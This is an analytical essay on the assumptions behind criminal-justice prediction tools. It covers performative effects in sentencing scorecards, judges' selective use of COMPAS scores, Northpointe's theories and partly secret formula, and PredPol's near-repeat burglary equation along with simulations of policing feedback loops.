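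The invented scorecard shows how a performative effect can hide in an accurate figure. Suppose people with 4 points have a 40% chance of rearrest within two years if they get probation, and a 60% chance within two years of release if they go to prison. In the past, judges sent three-quarters of them to prison. The rate in the table is then:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

The 55% is a correct average, but it doesn't apply to either of the sentences the judge is choosing between. If judges respond to it by imprisoning everyone with 4 points, the rate will rise to 60%, and a later study would find that the card had slightly underestimated the risk.

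A fact with no connection to crime can become a good predictor in the same way. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that judges used to imprison people with blue hair especially often. If prison causes reoffending, blue hair will predict reoffending in the records, but the link disappears among people who received the same sentence. By contrast, membership of a violent white supremacist group might predict further violence whatever the sentence. The comparison is harder in practice because judges choose sentences for reasons that may not be in the data. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that the test is crude and that better causal methods exist.

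Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose a standard called explainability-in-context. Under this standard, developers should explain how a tool interacts with the courts that use it, as well as how it calculates a score. In particular, the tool should give a separate prediction for each sentence the court might impose. For the 22-year-old, the report would then read "40% on probation, 60% after prison". They know of no existing tool that does this.

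Their paper sometimes calls instead for tools that predict only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction. The pair of predictions seems more useful. A judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know what difference the choice makes, and a tool that filtered out the effect of prison would hide that difference.

One objection is that such a high standard would stop courts from using helpful tools. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they aren't calling for a moratorium. A judge's private hunch that someone is dangerous can also be self-fulfilling, and is much harder to examine. They also accept that some performative effects are good, such as when a low score keeps someone out of prison when prison would have made them worse.

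Reforms can also make a prediction too pessimistic. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, describes "zombie predictions", which use data from before reforms such as text-message reminders and so overestimate the chance that defendants will miss court.

### What reformers expected and what judges do

Green mainly examines the theory of change behind risk tools, the account of how adopting them is supposed to improve criminal justice. Its two assumptions are that the tools will replace biased human judgement with objective decisions, and that this will lead to reform, above all to fewer people in jail or prison. In 2017, for example, Senators Kamala Harris and Rand Paul proposed replacing money bail with risk assessments so that release would depend on risk instead of wealth.

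Green disputes the first assumption, arguing that the tools move human discretion to other places. People still define risk, enter the data, set the thresholds and respond to the result. One study found that staff played down risk factors for minorities who had committed minor offences, and interpreted information about sexual or violent offenders so as to produce high scores. Thresholds can also change under political pressure. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several defendants whom courts had released on gun charges, the Attorney General's office pressed the courts to alter the tool so that it would recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk.

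The second assumption depends on judges following recommendations to release people, and they often haven't. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges tended to override such recommendations, and detention did not fall much or for long. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, departed from the tool 85% of the time and released far fewer defendants than it recommended. Courts also need alternatives to prison. *Judging Risk* reports that, among Virginia offenders whose low scores made them eligible for an alternative, 58% did not get one. In a survey, a strong majority of the state's judges said they lacked adequate alternatives.

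Green judges reforms by whether they move towards a society without prisons, a standard many supporters of risk tools would reject. Some of them might be satisfied with Kentucky's early results, since requiring judges to use the tool increased release for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, although it reduced release for those at high risk. But the evidence on overrides matters to anyone who adopts a tool to reduce detention, because an accurate score won't reduce it if judges ignore the score whenever it favours release.

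For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan asked 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts how they use the scores. Esthappan also interviewed other court staff and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes. Some judges turned to the score because they hadn't had time to read the file, even if they doubted the score's accuracy. One judge found the score useful only when it was very high or very low.

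Judges also set scores aside when they disagreed with them. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old with 0.1 grams of crack cocaine because the score reflected a long criminal history. The same judge detained a defendant with a low score who had used a gun with a high-capacity magazine, which the tool did not take into account. These decisions could equally be seen as a judge usefully filling in what a model leaves out or as a return to the personal judgement that the tool was supposed to restrain.

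Judges also had political reasons to cite scores in defense of their decisions. They feared that someone they released would commit a serious crime and land them in the newspaper, while they faced no similar scrutiny for detaining someone who would have been harmless. Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, and that this helps them justify punitive decisions. But in one of the clearest examples, a judge admitted to citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

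The study relies mostly on what judges said about themselves, and Esthappan did not systematically measure how the scores changed their decisions. But it makes it hard to assume that a given score has a predictable effect. Judges might base their decision on a "high risk" score in one case and not mention the same score in the next, depending on the charge and how busy the court is.

### Predicting rearrest openly

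A developer could accept that arrests are a poor measure of offending and still defend the scorecard by arguing that rearrest is a real, recorded event that the card predicts well. On this view, the only mistake is calling rearrest "reoffending". The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) avoids that mistake by describing pretrial tools as estimates of the probability of a new arrest or a missed court date. With this description, the 6% and 12% from the first example are both correct, and nobody has to estimate how many crimes go undetected.

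Predicting arrests is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how many people a county jail will have to book next year. But a judge deciding whom to detain needs a reason to care about arrests. Bao and colleagues note that American courts accept few grounds for detention before trial, among them preventing flight and violent crime, and a new arrest may involve neither. In the example, detaining a hundred people from the second group would prevent more arrests than detaining a hundred from the first, even though the same number in each hundred would have offended. To justify treating the groups differently, the court would have to claim that arrests reflect offending, which the developer had hoped to avoid claiming.

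Careful wording about what a model predicts may not be kept either. COMPAS's documentation defines the predicted outcome as a new arrest, yet Jacobs and Wallach quote a passage from it that describes actuarial risk assessment as "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending". If the people who wrote the definition can switch from arrest to reoffending, a judge with five minutes for a hearing probably will too.

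An accurate label also omits the conditions under which the prediction holds. One such condition is that police patrols stay the same, but patrols may change in response to predictions. A judge who reads "chance of rearrest" wouldn't learn that the figure combines the results of prison and probation, in proportions that depend on how earlier judges sentenced people.

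## Assumptions in the choice of predictors

The weights in COMPAS are secret, but the company that owns it published the theories of crime it drew on. This makes COMPAS a good case for studying what theories do in a risk model and how much they explain without the steps.

COMPAS dates from the 1990s. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, credits it to the psychometrician Tim Brennan and the corrections professional Dave Wells. The company behind it, Northpointe, has traded as equivant since January 2017. Karp reports that Wisconsin, California and Michigan have recently used it at sentencing, and many other states have used it at other stages, such as planning parole or assigning prisoners to programmes.

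A 2011 version of the questionnaire has 137 tick-box questions. Some answers come from criminal records and the rest from the person being assessed. Software combines the answers into scales and reports each as a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group that the agency selects. A decile of 8 on a risk scale therefore means that the person scored higher than about 70% of the comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of the predicted outcome. Risk scales are meant to predict new offences or missed court dates, while need scales describe problems that a probation officer might work on, such as drug use or unstable housing.

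### Six theories and the questions they support

Northpointe sets out six theories in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012):

- **Social learning:** people imitate behaviour they see around them and repeat it if it pays off.
- **Subculture:** some groups have their own norms, under which crime is ordinary.
- **Control:** self-control and ties to family, friends and work hold people back, and those who lack them have less to lose.
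- **Socialization breakdown:** a failed upbringing can produce someone selfish and ruthless who feels no guilt.
- **Criminal opportunity:** crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and nobody is guarding it.
- **Strain:** people turn to crime when they want success as much as everyone else but have no legitimate way to get it.

Northpointe bases the Criminal Associates/Peers scale on social learning and subculture theory, and the link from theory to questions is easy to follow. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the questions. The person says how many of their friends have been arrested, have served time, belong to gangs or regularly take drugs, and picks "none", "few", "half" or "most". If the score is high, Northpointe suggests that the supervising officer may need to restrict contact with those friends.

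Advising someone to avoid friends who have been arrested makes sense if those friends are teaching the person to offend. But someone who lives where police patrol heavily will have more friends with arrests even if those friends have taught them nothing of the kind. Answers about friends' arrests still help to predict arrest then, but keeping the person away from their friends achieves nothing.

Northpointe sometimes offers two theories for the same questions. The Family Criminality scale asks whether the person's parents and siblings have ever been arrested. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, children may learn at home that violence works, or they may inherit a disposition to antisocial behaviour. Northpointe suggests that high scorers limit contact with, for example, a criminal brother. This could help if social learning is the cause, but it would not change an inherited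 disposition.

The Criminal Opportunity scale combines even more theories: opportunity theory, control theory, and a theory that people stop offending as they age because they acquire spouses, children and jobs. Its questions cover employment, recent moves, neighbourhood gangs, boredom and whether there is a telephone at home. Boredom also has its own scale, which Northpointe connects to weak social ties, low self-control and the proverb about idle hands. An answer reporting boredom would support any of these theories equally, so a probation officer can't tell from it which one applies.

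For the Criminal Thinking scale, Northpointe admits that researchers disagree about which attitudes predict crime. It adapted psychologist Albert Bandura's approach, which examines how people excuse the harm they do. One item is "A hungry person has a right to steal." Many people who have never stolen anything would agree with that. Two other items ask whether people get into trouble because they lack education or the chance of a decent job. Agreement apparently counts as criminal thinking, since Northpointe's description of the scale includes the belief that social pressures can justify crime. Yet strain theory, which Northpointe lists among the theories that staff should use, explains offending in much the same way.

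### From the theories to the risk score

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* presents the six theories in a chapter on interpreting a case. Northpointe describes three levels of skill in reading the bar chart of a person's scores. The lowest is "Big bars, bad – little bars, good." At the highest, staff use the theories to explain how the scores fit together and how the person came to offend. For example, COMPAS sorts men into eight types, and one type is poor, isolated men in their thirties with few criminal friends or relatives. Northpointe comments that this pattern counts against a social learning explanation. The theories clearly shaped the need scales and guide how staff interpret the results, but this does not show how far they shaped the predictions.

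Northpointe gives a formula for one risk scale, violent recidivism. With a number added to each weight to keep them apart, it is:

risk score = −(*w*₁ × age) − (*w*₂ × age at first arrest) + (*w*₃ × history of violence) + (*w*₄ × vocation/education) + (*w*₅ × history of noncompliance)

History of violence mostly counts past arrests for violent offences. Noncompliance includes acts such as violating probation or missing court. The vocation/education scale uses about a dozen questions on schooling, work and job prospects, and a high score means more problems. The guide writes every weight as *w* and gives no values. Each weight depends on how strongly the input was related to new violent offences in the company's data.

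Northpointe says it built the scale from characteristics it "found to be predictive". For the two history scales, it cites research showing that past violence or deep involvement in crime predicts more of the same, but this finding doesn't explain why. It similarly chose candidate predictors for its pretrial scale from factors that earlier pretrial studies had found to predict failure. Vocation/education is the only input to the violence formula with much social theory behind it. Northpointe explains it through social capital, the idea that education, contacts and a work record give a person better chances in life.

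Vocation/education is also a need scale, although Northpointe states elsewhere in the guide that it does not use need scales "to directly predict recidivism". It may have made an exception for this scale because it predicts relatively well. Northpointe tested eleven need scales on 6,485 California prisoners who were about to be released. Each step up the ten-point vocation/education scale was associated with an 11% higher rate of return to prison for breaking the terms of parole, the largest increase among the eleven scales. The increase for Criminal Thinking was 6%.

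Theory therefore seems to have had its main influence earlier, when the company decided what to ask. Data then determined which answers counted and by how much, but a statistical method can't select a fact that nobody collected. COMPAS has a scale about the person's neighbourhood, with questions on crime, gangs, drugs, weapons and victims, but none on how often the police come by. This omission is unsurprising, since all six theories are about why people offend. But the general recidivism scale predicts arrests, and explaining arrests also requires an account of whom the police arrest, which the published theories don't include.

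Northpointe's descriptions of its recidivism scales are inconsistent even about which inputs they use. In 2009 Northpointe described criminal associates as one of the main components of both scales, but the list of components under each description leaves them out, so a defendant can't tell from that page whether their friends count against them. The 2009 description of the violence scale also includes arrest for a current assault, whereas the 2012 guide explains why the current offence is not part of the calculation.

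The number of inputs has also caused confusion. Critics, including Rudin, have described COMPAS as using more than 130 factors. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 questions concern needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Both counts can mislead. An input may be a whole scale, so many more than six questions affect the result, but Rudin and two co-authors later accepted that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137.

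### Questions about attitudes and friends

People read Criminal Thinking and Criminal Associates as risk scores, so a weak theory behind them can do harm even if they are not in the risk formulas. Karp thinks they probably are not, though the formulas' secrecy makes it impossible to be sure.

One COMPAS report reproduced by Karp is titled "Risk Assessment" and puts the need scales on the same page as the risk scales, with labels such as "Unlikely" and "Highly Probable". The labels are supposed to indicate how likely a person is to have a given problem. In his brief for a Wisconsin appeal, one defendant took them to mean that his "criminal personality" was unlikely to lead to reoffending. Karp also quotes a sentencing transcript in which the speaker treats high need scores as a way to predict criminal behaviour. The company warns in its guide that the need scales are not meant to be predictive,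 but Karp sees no reason to think that judges read it.

Other tools count attitudes directly. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised has 54 equally weighted items, including criminal acquaintances, a criminal family or spouse, and an unfavourable attitude to convention. Idaho's scoring guide for the attitude item distinguishes someone "supportive of a relatively pro-social lifestyle" from someone committed to society's institutions and their values. This distinction is difficult to draw after one interview. In a 2003 study for Pennsylvania's parole board, assessors agreed on the attitude item 72% of the time, below the board's minimum standard of 80%.

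Karp concludes that attitude and associate items correlate only weakly with reoffending, that nobody has shown that they cause it, and that including them has made risk tools less accurate. Extra items can make a prediction worse when every item has equal weight, because a point for a badly measured attitude then changes the total as much as a point for a past conviction. A method that fits the weights to data could give the attitude item a weight near zero.

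The case for these items rests heavily on a 1996 review by Paul Gendreau and colleagues that pooled many earlier studies. Northpointe cites it repeatedly and counts antisocial attitudes and antisocial friends among its "big five" risk factors. Karp replies that the review "is not an oracle". The California figures partly fit both positions. Criminal Thinking did predict return to prison, but Northpointe itself calls the effects of the need scales "fairly modest". The scales were also tested one at a time, so the results don't show that attitudes improve prediction once a court knows a person's age and record.

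It is also doubtful that the tools are measuring the same thing when they measure attitudes. To support its need scales, Northpointe reports how closely they agreed with matching scales on the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement:

| COMPAS scale | Agreement with its counterpart |
|---|---|
| Criminal Involvement | 0.64 |
| Residential Instability | 0.57 |
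| Criminal Associates/Peers | 0.48 |
| Criminal Attitudes | 0.20 |
| Family Criminality | 0.16 |
| Leisure | 0.05 |

Northpointe calls the full set of results "very strong evidence" of construct validity. That is reasonable for criminal history and housing, but the two tools agree so weakly on attitudes that someone with a bad score on one could easily have a good score on the other. Northpointe suggests that where agreement is weak, the tools are measuring different facets of the same construct. If so, a judge who reads "criminal attitudes" needs to know which facet was measured and why it should matter.

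Karp also argues that using a defendant's abstract beliefs at sentencing can violate the First Amendment, which would be a problem even if the items predicted well.

### Scores that look wrong

A probation officer may find that a person with no violent record has a high violence score, or that someone with several assaults has a low one. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* discusses these "counter-intuitive predictions" in a section that is the closest Northpointe comes to explaining an individual score.

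Its main example is a 51-year-old man first arrested at 33. He has arrests for two misdemeanour assaults, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence, which put him in the top decile for history of violence. His violence *risk* is only in decile 3, because he has always complied with supervision and his age lowers the score a great deal. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, the same violent record would put him in decile 8. Conversely, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on probation can score medium or high for violence risk without any arrest for violence.

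Northpointe explains that a scale based almost entirely on past violence would predict poorly. This procedural explanation, supported by some statistics, is good but limited. An officer learns from it which inputs lowered the score and that the result isn't a malfunction.

The six theories play no part in it, although they could have been useful here. For example, one theory is that people offend less as they age because they gain families and steady work. If that is right, the 51-year-old deserves credit for his age only if he has those ties. The formula has an input for work but none for marriage or children, so it would give a recently divorced man with no contact with his children the same credit as a settled father. If people instead offend less because they become less impulsive with age, both men deserve the credit. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computer in about 10%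 of cases and encourages them to override it when they know of special circumstances. An officer who knew why age was in the formula could better judge whether a divorce was such a circumstance.

The section also makes errors harder to spot. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) searched records from Broward County, Florida, for people with serious histories and low scores. One person with 22 arrests, whose charges included armed robbery, was in the lowest decile for violence. Someone may have typed in the wrong record, or the score may have been correct, as in the 51-year-old's case. Rudin and colleagues couldn't tell which, and neither could a defendant or a victim, because checking would require the actual calculation.

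### How age enters the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker also used the Broward County data to test the published formula. The formula is linear in age, so each extra year lowers the score by the same amount, whether the person is turning 20 or 60.

They couldn't simply estimate the weights, because they had no answers to the questions on work, education and drugs. Instead they considered the lowest score that anyone of a given age could get. Age at first arrest lowers the score, so the best value it can have is the person's current age, as it is for someone whose first arrest is the present one. The other three inputs can only raise the score. If they are all at their minimum, which we can set to zero, the formula reduces to:

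lowest score = −(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × age

On a graph of scores against age, the bottom edge of the cloud of points should therefore be a straight line. It turned out to be a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. Rudin and colleagues approximated it for the violence score with four straight pieces:

| Age | Fall in the raw score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
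| 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over 48 | 0.026 |

A year of ageing at 20 lowers the score about eight times as much as a year of ageing at 50. Ageing from 18 to 21 lowers it by about 0.6. That is a difference of two or three deciles in the middle of the range, where neighbouring deciles are 0.2 to 0.3 apart on the national norms in the 2012 guide.

The argument depends on the data containing, for most ages, at least one person with the lowest possible value on everything else. Rudin and colleagues could confirm this fairly well for criminal history but not for vocation/education. The vocation/education questions cover having a trade and working full time for the past year, and few 18-year-olds can claim both. If no 18-year-old in the data had the minimum, the bottom edge would be too high at young ages and would curve in just this way, even if the formula were linear. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge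 that only the company can check their reconstruction.

The company's reply made the curve more believable. In a response quoted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza objected on the company's behalf that the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a full technical one. They said the guide was for practitioners and that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues dispute that the description was informal, since it is an equation, but they take the reply as a sign that the company did transform age before putting it into the formula.

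The formula gives a wrong idea of how much difference a few years make to a teenager, which a probation officer might well care about. The company could fairly say that officers don't need every technical detail in a training manual, but one sentence in the guide would have been enough to explain that age counts for more among the young.

The uncertainty also affected outsiders' research on race. ProPublica had found that black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than white defendants of similar age and record, but it adjusted for age using three broad bands, which is a poor approximation if the score drops quickly in the early twenties. Rudin and colleagues found that adding race to their own models barely improved their predictions of the score, and concluded that the score depends on race weakly at most once age and criminal history are known. They had also reported, using counts of charges,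 that the score hardly seemed to depend on criminal history. After the company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, they redid the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer relationship.

### Whether the theory adds anything

Rudin and colleagues report that the company defends COMPAS more broadly by saying that it contains many scores for different purposes, each based on criminological theory. They describe COMPAS as the product of "years of painstaking theoretical and empirical sociological study", but object that the data support it no better than they support models built on other theories, or on no theory.

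The evidence on accuracy supports them. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would get 50%. In a sample of 2,328 people from New York's probation system, Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) reports between 68% and 71% for the general recidivism scale. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* reported that a scale with just two questions was about as accurate as COMPAS. In its response, equivant suspected that the researchers had tested the short scale on the same data they had used to build it, which would make the scale look more accurate than it is. But it also welcomed the finding of "virtually equal" accuracy as further confirmation that COMPAS reaches the accepted standard of 70%. If a scale with two questions is equally accurate, though, that standard can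 be met without six theories.

None of this shows that the theories are false. Models built on very different accounts of crime can predict equally well as long as nothing changes, as with the disposition and policing theories of the invented scorecard. The company can also answer that the theories were never mainly meant for prediction. Equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* stresses that the company's tools are as much about people's needs as about their risks. On that view, the right test is whether people do better when staff plan their supervision around the need scales, for example by helping them find work or new friends. Northpointe's validity studies in the guide instead show that the need scales are related to criminal history, to other tools and to later return to prison, as one would expect whether the needs cause crime or merely accompany it.

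Rudin and colleagues also give an example of a theory that could go out of date. If COMPAS assumes that risk falls steadily with age, that assumption may no longer be right in parts of the United States, where the relationship between age and crime has changed a great deal. Researchers could check the assumption against recent arrest records, but they would need to know that the model makes it, and in what form.

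In response to criticism of its secrecy, the company says that every agency using its tools has "full access" to the variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues point out that the agency is not the person being scored. The court may not have access either. Karp mentions a 2021 Michigan case in which the sentencing judge did not know what factors had gone into the risk score. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the company shared the basics of its formula with journalists, including the role of education and employment, but not the specific calculations. Later, in 2020, the company was seeking to make its model public under a patent, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change.

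Eric Loomis, whose challenge to his sentence reached Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016, could not get the calculations either. The court noted that Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors or determines the scores. As a remedy, the court required presentence reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges, among other things, that the company has used its proprietary rights to prevent this disclosure. Judges still can't see how the scores are calculated.

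A defendant in Loomis's position who finds the guide can learn which inputs go into the violence score and which of them raise it. If they are out of work, they can learn that this probably counts against them, and a paragraph about social capital suggests why. They can't find out whether unemployment moved their score by one decile or by four, or whether unemployed people in their county commit more violence or only get arrested more.

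## Assumptions in the mathematical form of a model

COMPAS's calculations are secret, but the developers of PredPol, a program that forecasts where in a city burglaries and car thefts will happen, published their equation. They took it from earthquake research because its mathematical form matched a theory of crime.

That theory is the near-repeat thesis, the claim that one crime raises the risk of another nearby for a short time. A burglar who has just broken into a house knows the street, and may come back for the neighbours' valuables or for whatever the first victim has replaced. Townsley, Homel and Chaseling (2003) tested the idea in *Infectious Burglaries*, using methods epidemiologists use to study contagious disease. According to NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, the extra risk usually extends one or two blocks and lasts a few days to a week.

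Earthquakes follow a similar pattern, since one earthquake makes others nearby more likely. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler, Short and colleagues plotted the time between burglaries less than 200 metres apart in the San Fernando Valley, Los Angeles. Unusually many of the gaps were short, as they were between neighbouring earthquakes in Southern California. The researchers therefore adapted a standard model of aftershocks to burglary, and two of them later founded PredPol.

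### The equation and its two terms

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that they tested with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres square and calculates a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time *t*, here in burglaries per day.
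- μ is the background rate, which stays the same from day to day.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier burglary in the box, and Σ adds up one term for each of them.
- θ is the average number of further burglaries that each burglary directly triggers.
- ω sets how fast the extra risk fades.

A box with μ = 0.02 a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 has a rate λ of 0.02, or one burglary every 50 days, if it has had no burglaries for a long time. A burglary adds θω = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, raising the rate to 0.05. Ten days later the extra risk has shrunk to 0.03 × exp(−1) = 0.011, so the rate is about 0.031. After 30 days it has fallen to 0.0215. Every morning the program ranked the boxes by λ and put the top 20 on a map for the officers.

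The second term encodes the near-repeat thesis. If θ is set to zero, this term vanishes and the forecast becomes a map of the places with the most crime over the past year. The first term allows for a different theory, that some places are always riskier than others. Users don't have to assume that burglary is mostly contagious, because the data determine how much of the risk goes into each term.

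They do so indirectly, since police records don't show which burglaries triggered which. The program starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each burglary belongs to the background. For a second burglary on day ten in the example, this probability is 0.02 ÷ 0.031, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that the first burglary triggered it. The program then re-estimates μ, θ and ω from these probabilities and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing much, without using any information about whether the same burglar came back.

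The borrowed equation also involves an assumption about measurement, because tᵢ is the time of a crime but the program only has the times of recorded crimes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a remark that this matters less with earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere". A high crime forecast for a street may well also lead police officers to find more crime there, whereas an earthquake forecast doesn't affect how many earthquakes a seismograph detects.

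The equation also has no term for patrols preventing crime. Mohler and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that a chain of near repeats can end on its own or because police interrupt it, and that police interruption is "unaccounted for by the model". They suggest adding the times and places of patrols to future versions.

### Contagious burglary or risky places

*Repeat burglary victimisation* (Johnson, 2008) compares two explanations for why burglars target the same places again, which criminologists call boost and flag. In the boost explanation, the first burglary raises the risk of the next. In the flag explanation, something about the place, such as a hidden back door, attracts one burglar after another, and the first burglary does not affect the risk of the next.

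The flag account can produce an apparent boost. Suppose half the boxes in a town have a constant rate of 0.01 burglaries a day and the other half have a constant rate of 0.05, for an average of 0.03. A box that has just had a burglary is five times as likely to come from the higher-rate half as from the other. The average rate in boxes that have just had a burglary is therefore 5/6 × 0.05 + 1/6 × 0.01 = 0.043, which is 44% above the town's average, even though no burglary has affected any other.

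Timing can distinguish the accounts. If risky places are the whole explanation, the rate in those boxes stays at 0.043 indefinitely, whereas a boost fades. Johnson simulated burglaries among households with different levels of risk, and the runs that included a boost matched real burglary patterns much better than those without one. *Measuring and Modeling Repeat and Near-Repeat Burglary Effects* (Short, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2009) also found that burglaries depended on earlier ones more than chance could explain.

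The usual statistical check is the Knox test. A researcher counts the pairs of burglaries that are close in both space and time, for example within 200 metres and seven days. The researcher then shuffles the dates among the addresses and recounts the close pairs, 99 or 999 times. Each address keeps the same number of burglaries, so permanently risky places can't produce a surplus of close pairs over the shuffled counts.

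Changes in the risk of places can look like contagion between burglaries. Ornstein and Hammond (2016), in *The Burglary Boost*, simulated a city of 10,000 blocks with no boost, meaning that a burglary did not raise the risk of others nearby. Instead, a different patch of 400 blocks became riskier every 30 days. When the increase in risk was large, the Knox test often indicated contagion anyway. They then analysed 52,757 real burglaries in Washington, DC, one month at a time, and found on average about 1.1 times as many pairs of burglaries close in both space and time as expected by chance. When they analysed a year at a time, they found 1.4 times as many. A boost that fades within weeks should give about the same figure either way, so some of the apparent contagion probably came from neighbourhoods becoming safer or more dangerous.

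Ornstein and Hammond still think some of it is real. They cite research showing that repeat offenders often burgle nearby houses within a short time, and that burglaries close together in space and time are more likely to share a point of entry or tools. This evidence seems stronger to me than another test on dates and addresses, because it concerns what burglars did.

PredPol's equation has a similar weakness. It gives each box a single background rate for the whole year, so if the street lights fail in March and burglaries rise, the equation will count some of the increase as near repeats. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) simulated crime with a related model, then estimated θ without one of the local features that affected crime. The estimate was too high by 0.18 on average, and the extra risk seemed to last 70% longer than it did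 in the simulation. With an error of that size, the true value of θ in the example would be 0.12 instead of 0.3. In Pittsburgh, they estimated that each burglary triggered or predicted 0.59 others, down from a higher estimate made with fewer facts about each block.

The developers' results suggest that near repeats played a fairly small part. In the 2011 paper, Mohler and colleagues attributed 13.1% of 5,376 burglaries to triggering, and about 63% of those were at the same house as before. That leaves about one burglary in twenty as a near repeat at another address. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97% of the program's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. A boost should mostly have faded by then, so the background rate probably kept those boxes on the map.

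*5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, by Purves, Davis and Gilbert, describes PredPol as premised on the near-repeat effect. This is a fair description of the equation, but if a resident asked why officers kept coming to the same corner, the background rate μ would usually have been a better explanation. The near-repeat term did improve the predictions, though. According to Reinhart's *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), a test on past crimes found that the two terms together predicted better than either did alone.

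### A simulated city with random crime

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that the choice of such a model can produce biased policing even if the data are unbiased. To test this, they ran PredPol's published algorithm on an artificial city made up of a 40-by-40 grid of cells.

The artificial crime data came in two versions. In the random version, every crime was equally likely to fall in any cell. This version represented positivist criminology, which explains crime by causes beyond the offender's control, such as poverty or psychology. The clustered version represented the near-repeat thesis and put 2%, 10% or 30% of the crimes from the first five days in 32 randomly chosen cells. After those five days, crime was random in both versions.

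The police in the simulation recorded only some of the crimes. Chapman and colleagues compared British police data with a national survey of victims and set the basic recording rate at 30%. They assumed officers would go wherever the model sent them and would record more crime there. In cells where the predicted risk was at least two standard deviations below average, recording stayed at the basic rate. The rate rose with the predicted risk and reached its maximum at two standard deviations above average. Each day, the model forecast the risk, the police recorded crimes by this rule, and the model updated itself from the new records.

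By day 10 the cells were separating into two groups, one with much more recorded crime than the other for the same amount of true crime. The separation was clear on day 48, even in the random version. A cell that happened to have a few extra crimes got a higher prediction, which brought more police, who recorded more crime and so raised the next prediction.

To measure the separation, Chapman and colleagues plotted each cell's recorded crime against its true crime and had a standard program divide the points into two groups. They then calculated a silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the other group, *b*:

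silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

A cell scores 0.8 if its average distance is 2 from its own group and 10 from the other group. Chapman and colleagues took an overall score of 0.55 or below to mean little separation, and one above 0.75 to mean a degree of separation that needs careful interpretation. Scores in between are ambiguous, since even points spread evenly along a line, with no real groups, score about 0.63 when a program splits them in half.

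### What the loop needs

Chapman and colleagues also ran a small test in which patrols had no effect on the records. The model then usually classified random crime as background, which is correct. The cells also didn't separate in another run, where the basic recording rate was higher and patrols could raise it only a little. So the loop needs both the model and the assumption that patrols substantially increase recording. Chapman and colleagues write in their abstract that a model "on its own even without biased data" can create biased loops. But after the first day of patrols the model's data were biased, because the records depended on where the police had been even though true crime was still random.

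It is also unclear whether the near-repeat term is to blame. Suppose two cells have 20 drug offences a year each, and police record 30% of offences without extra patrols and 60% with them. By chance, they record 7 in the first cell and 5 in the second. A program that sends patrols to the cell with more recorded crime will choose the first. The next year police record about 12 offences in the first cell and 6 in the second, so the program chooses the first again, even though it has no theory of contagion. To show that the near-repeat term matters, Chapman and colleagues would have had to compare PredPol with a version that lacks it.

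*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares predictive policing with ordinary hotspot policing in simulations of Baltimore. Feedback loops concentrated the police under the models it examined. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, but its bias usually grew faster. The ranking on some measures also depended on how long the simulation ran, so results from 48 days call for caution.

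The artificial data represent the two theories of crime poorly. Chapman and colleagues concede that uniformly random crime "does not mimic the reality" that positivists expect, and say they chose it for the starkest possible contrast. Someone who thinks poverty causes crime would expect more crime in poor neighbourhoods. The clustered data also match the near-repeat thesis poorly, because no crime in them triggers another. Instead, 32 cells start out riskier, which is closer to the flag account.

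The simulated city also had an enormous amount of crime, with 16,000 crimes a day in one of the clustered runs. By comparison, the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, which covers about 1,500 of PredPol's boxes, had about nine burglaries and car crimes a day.

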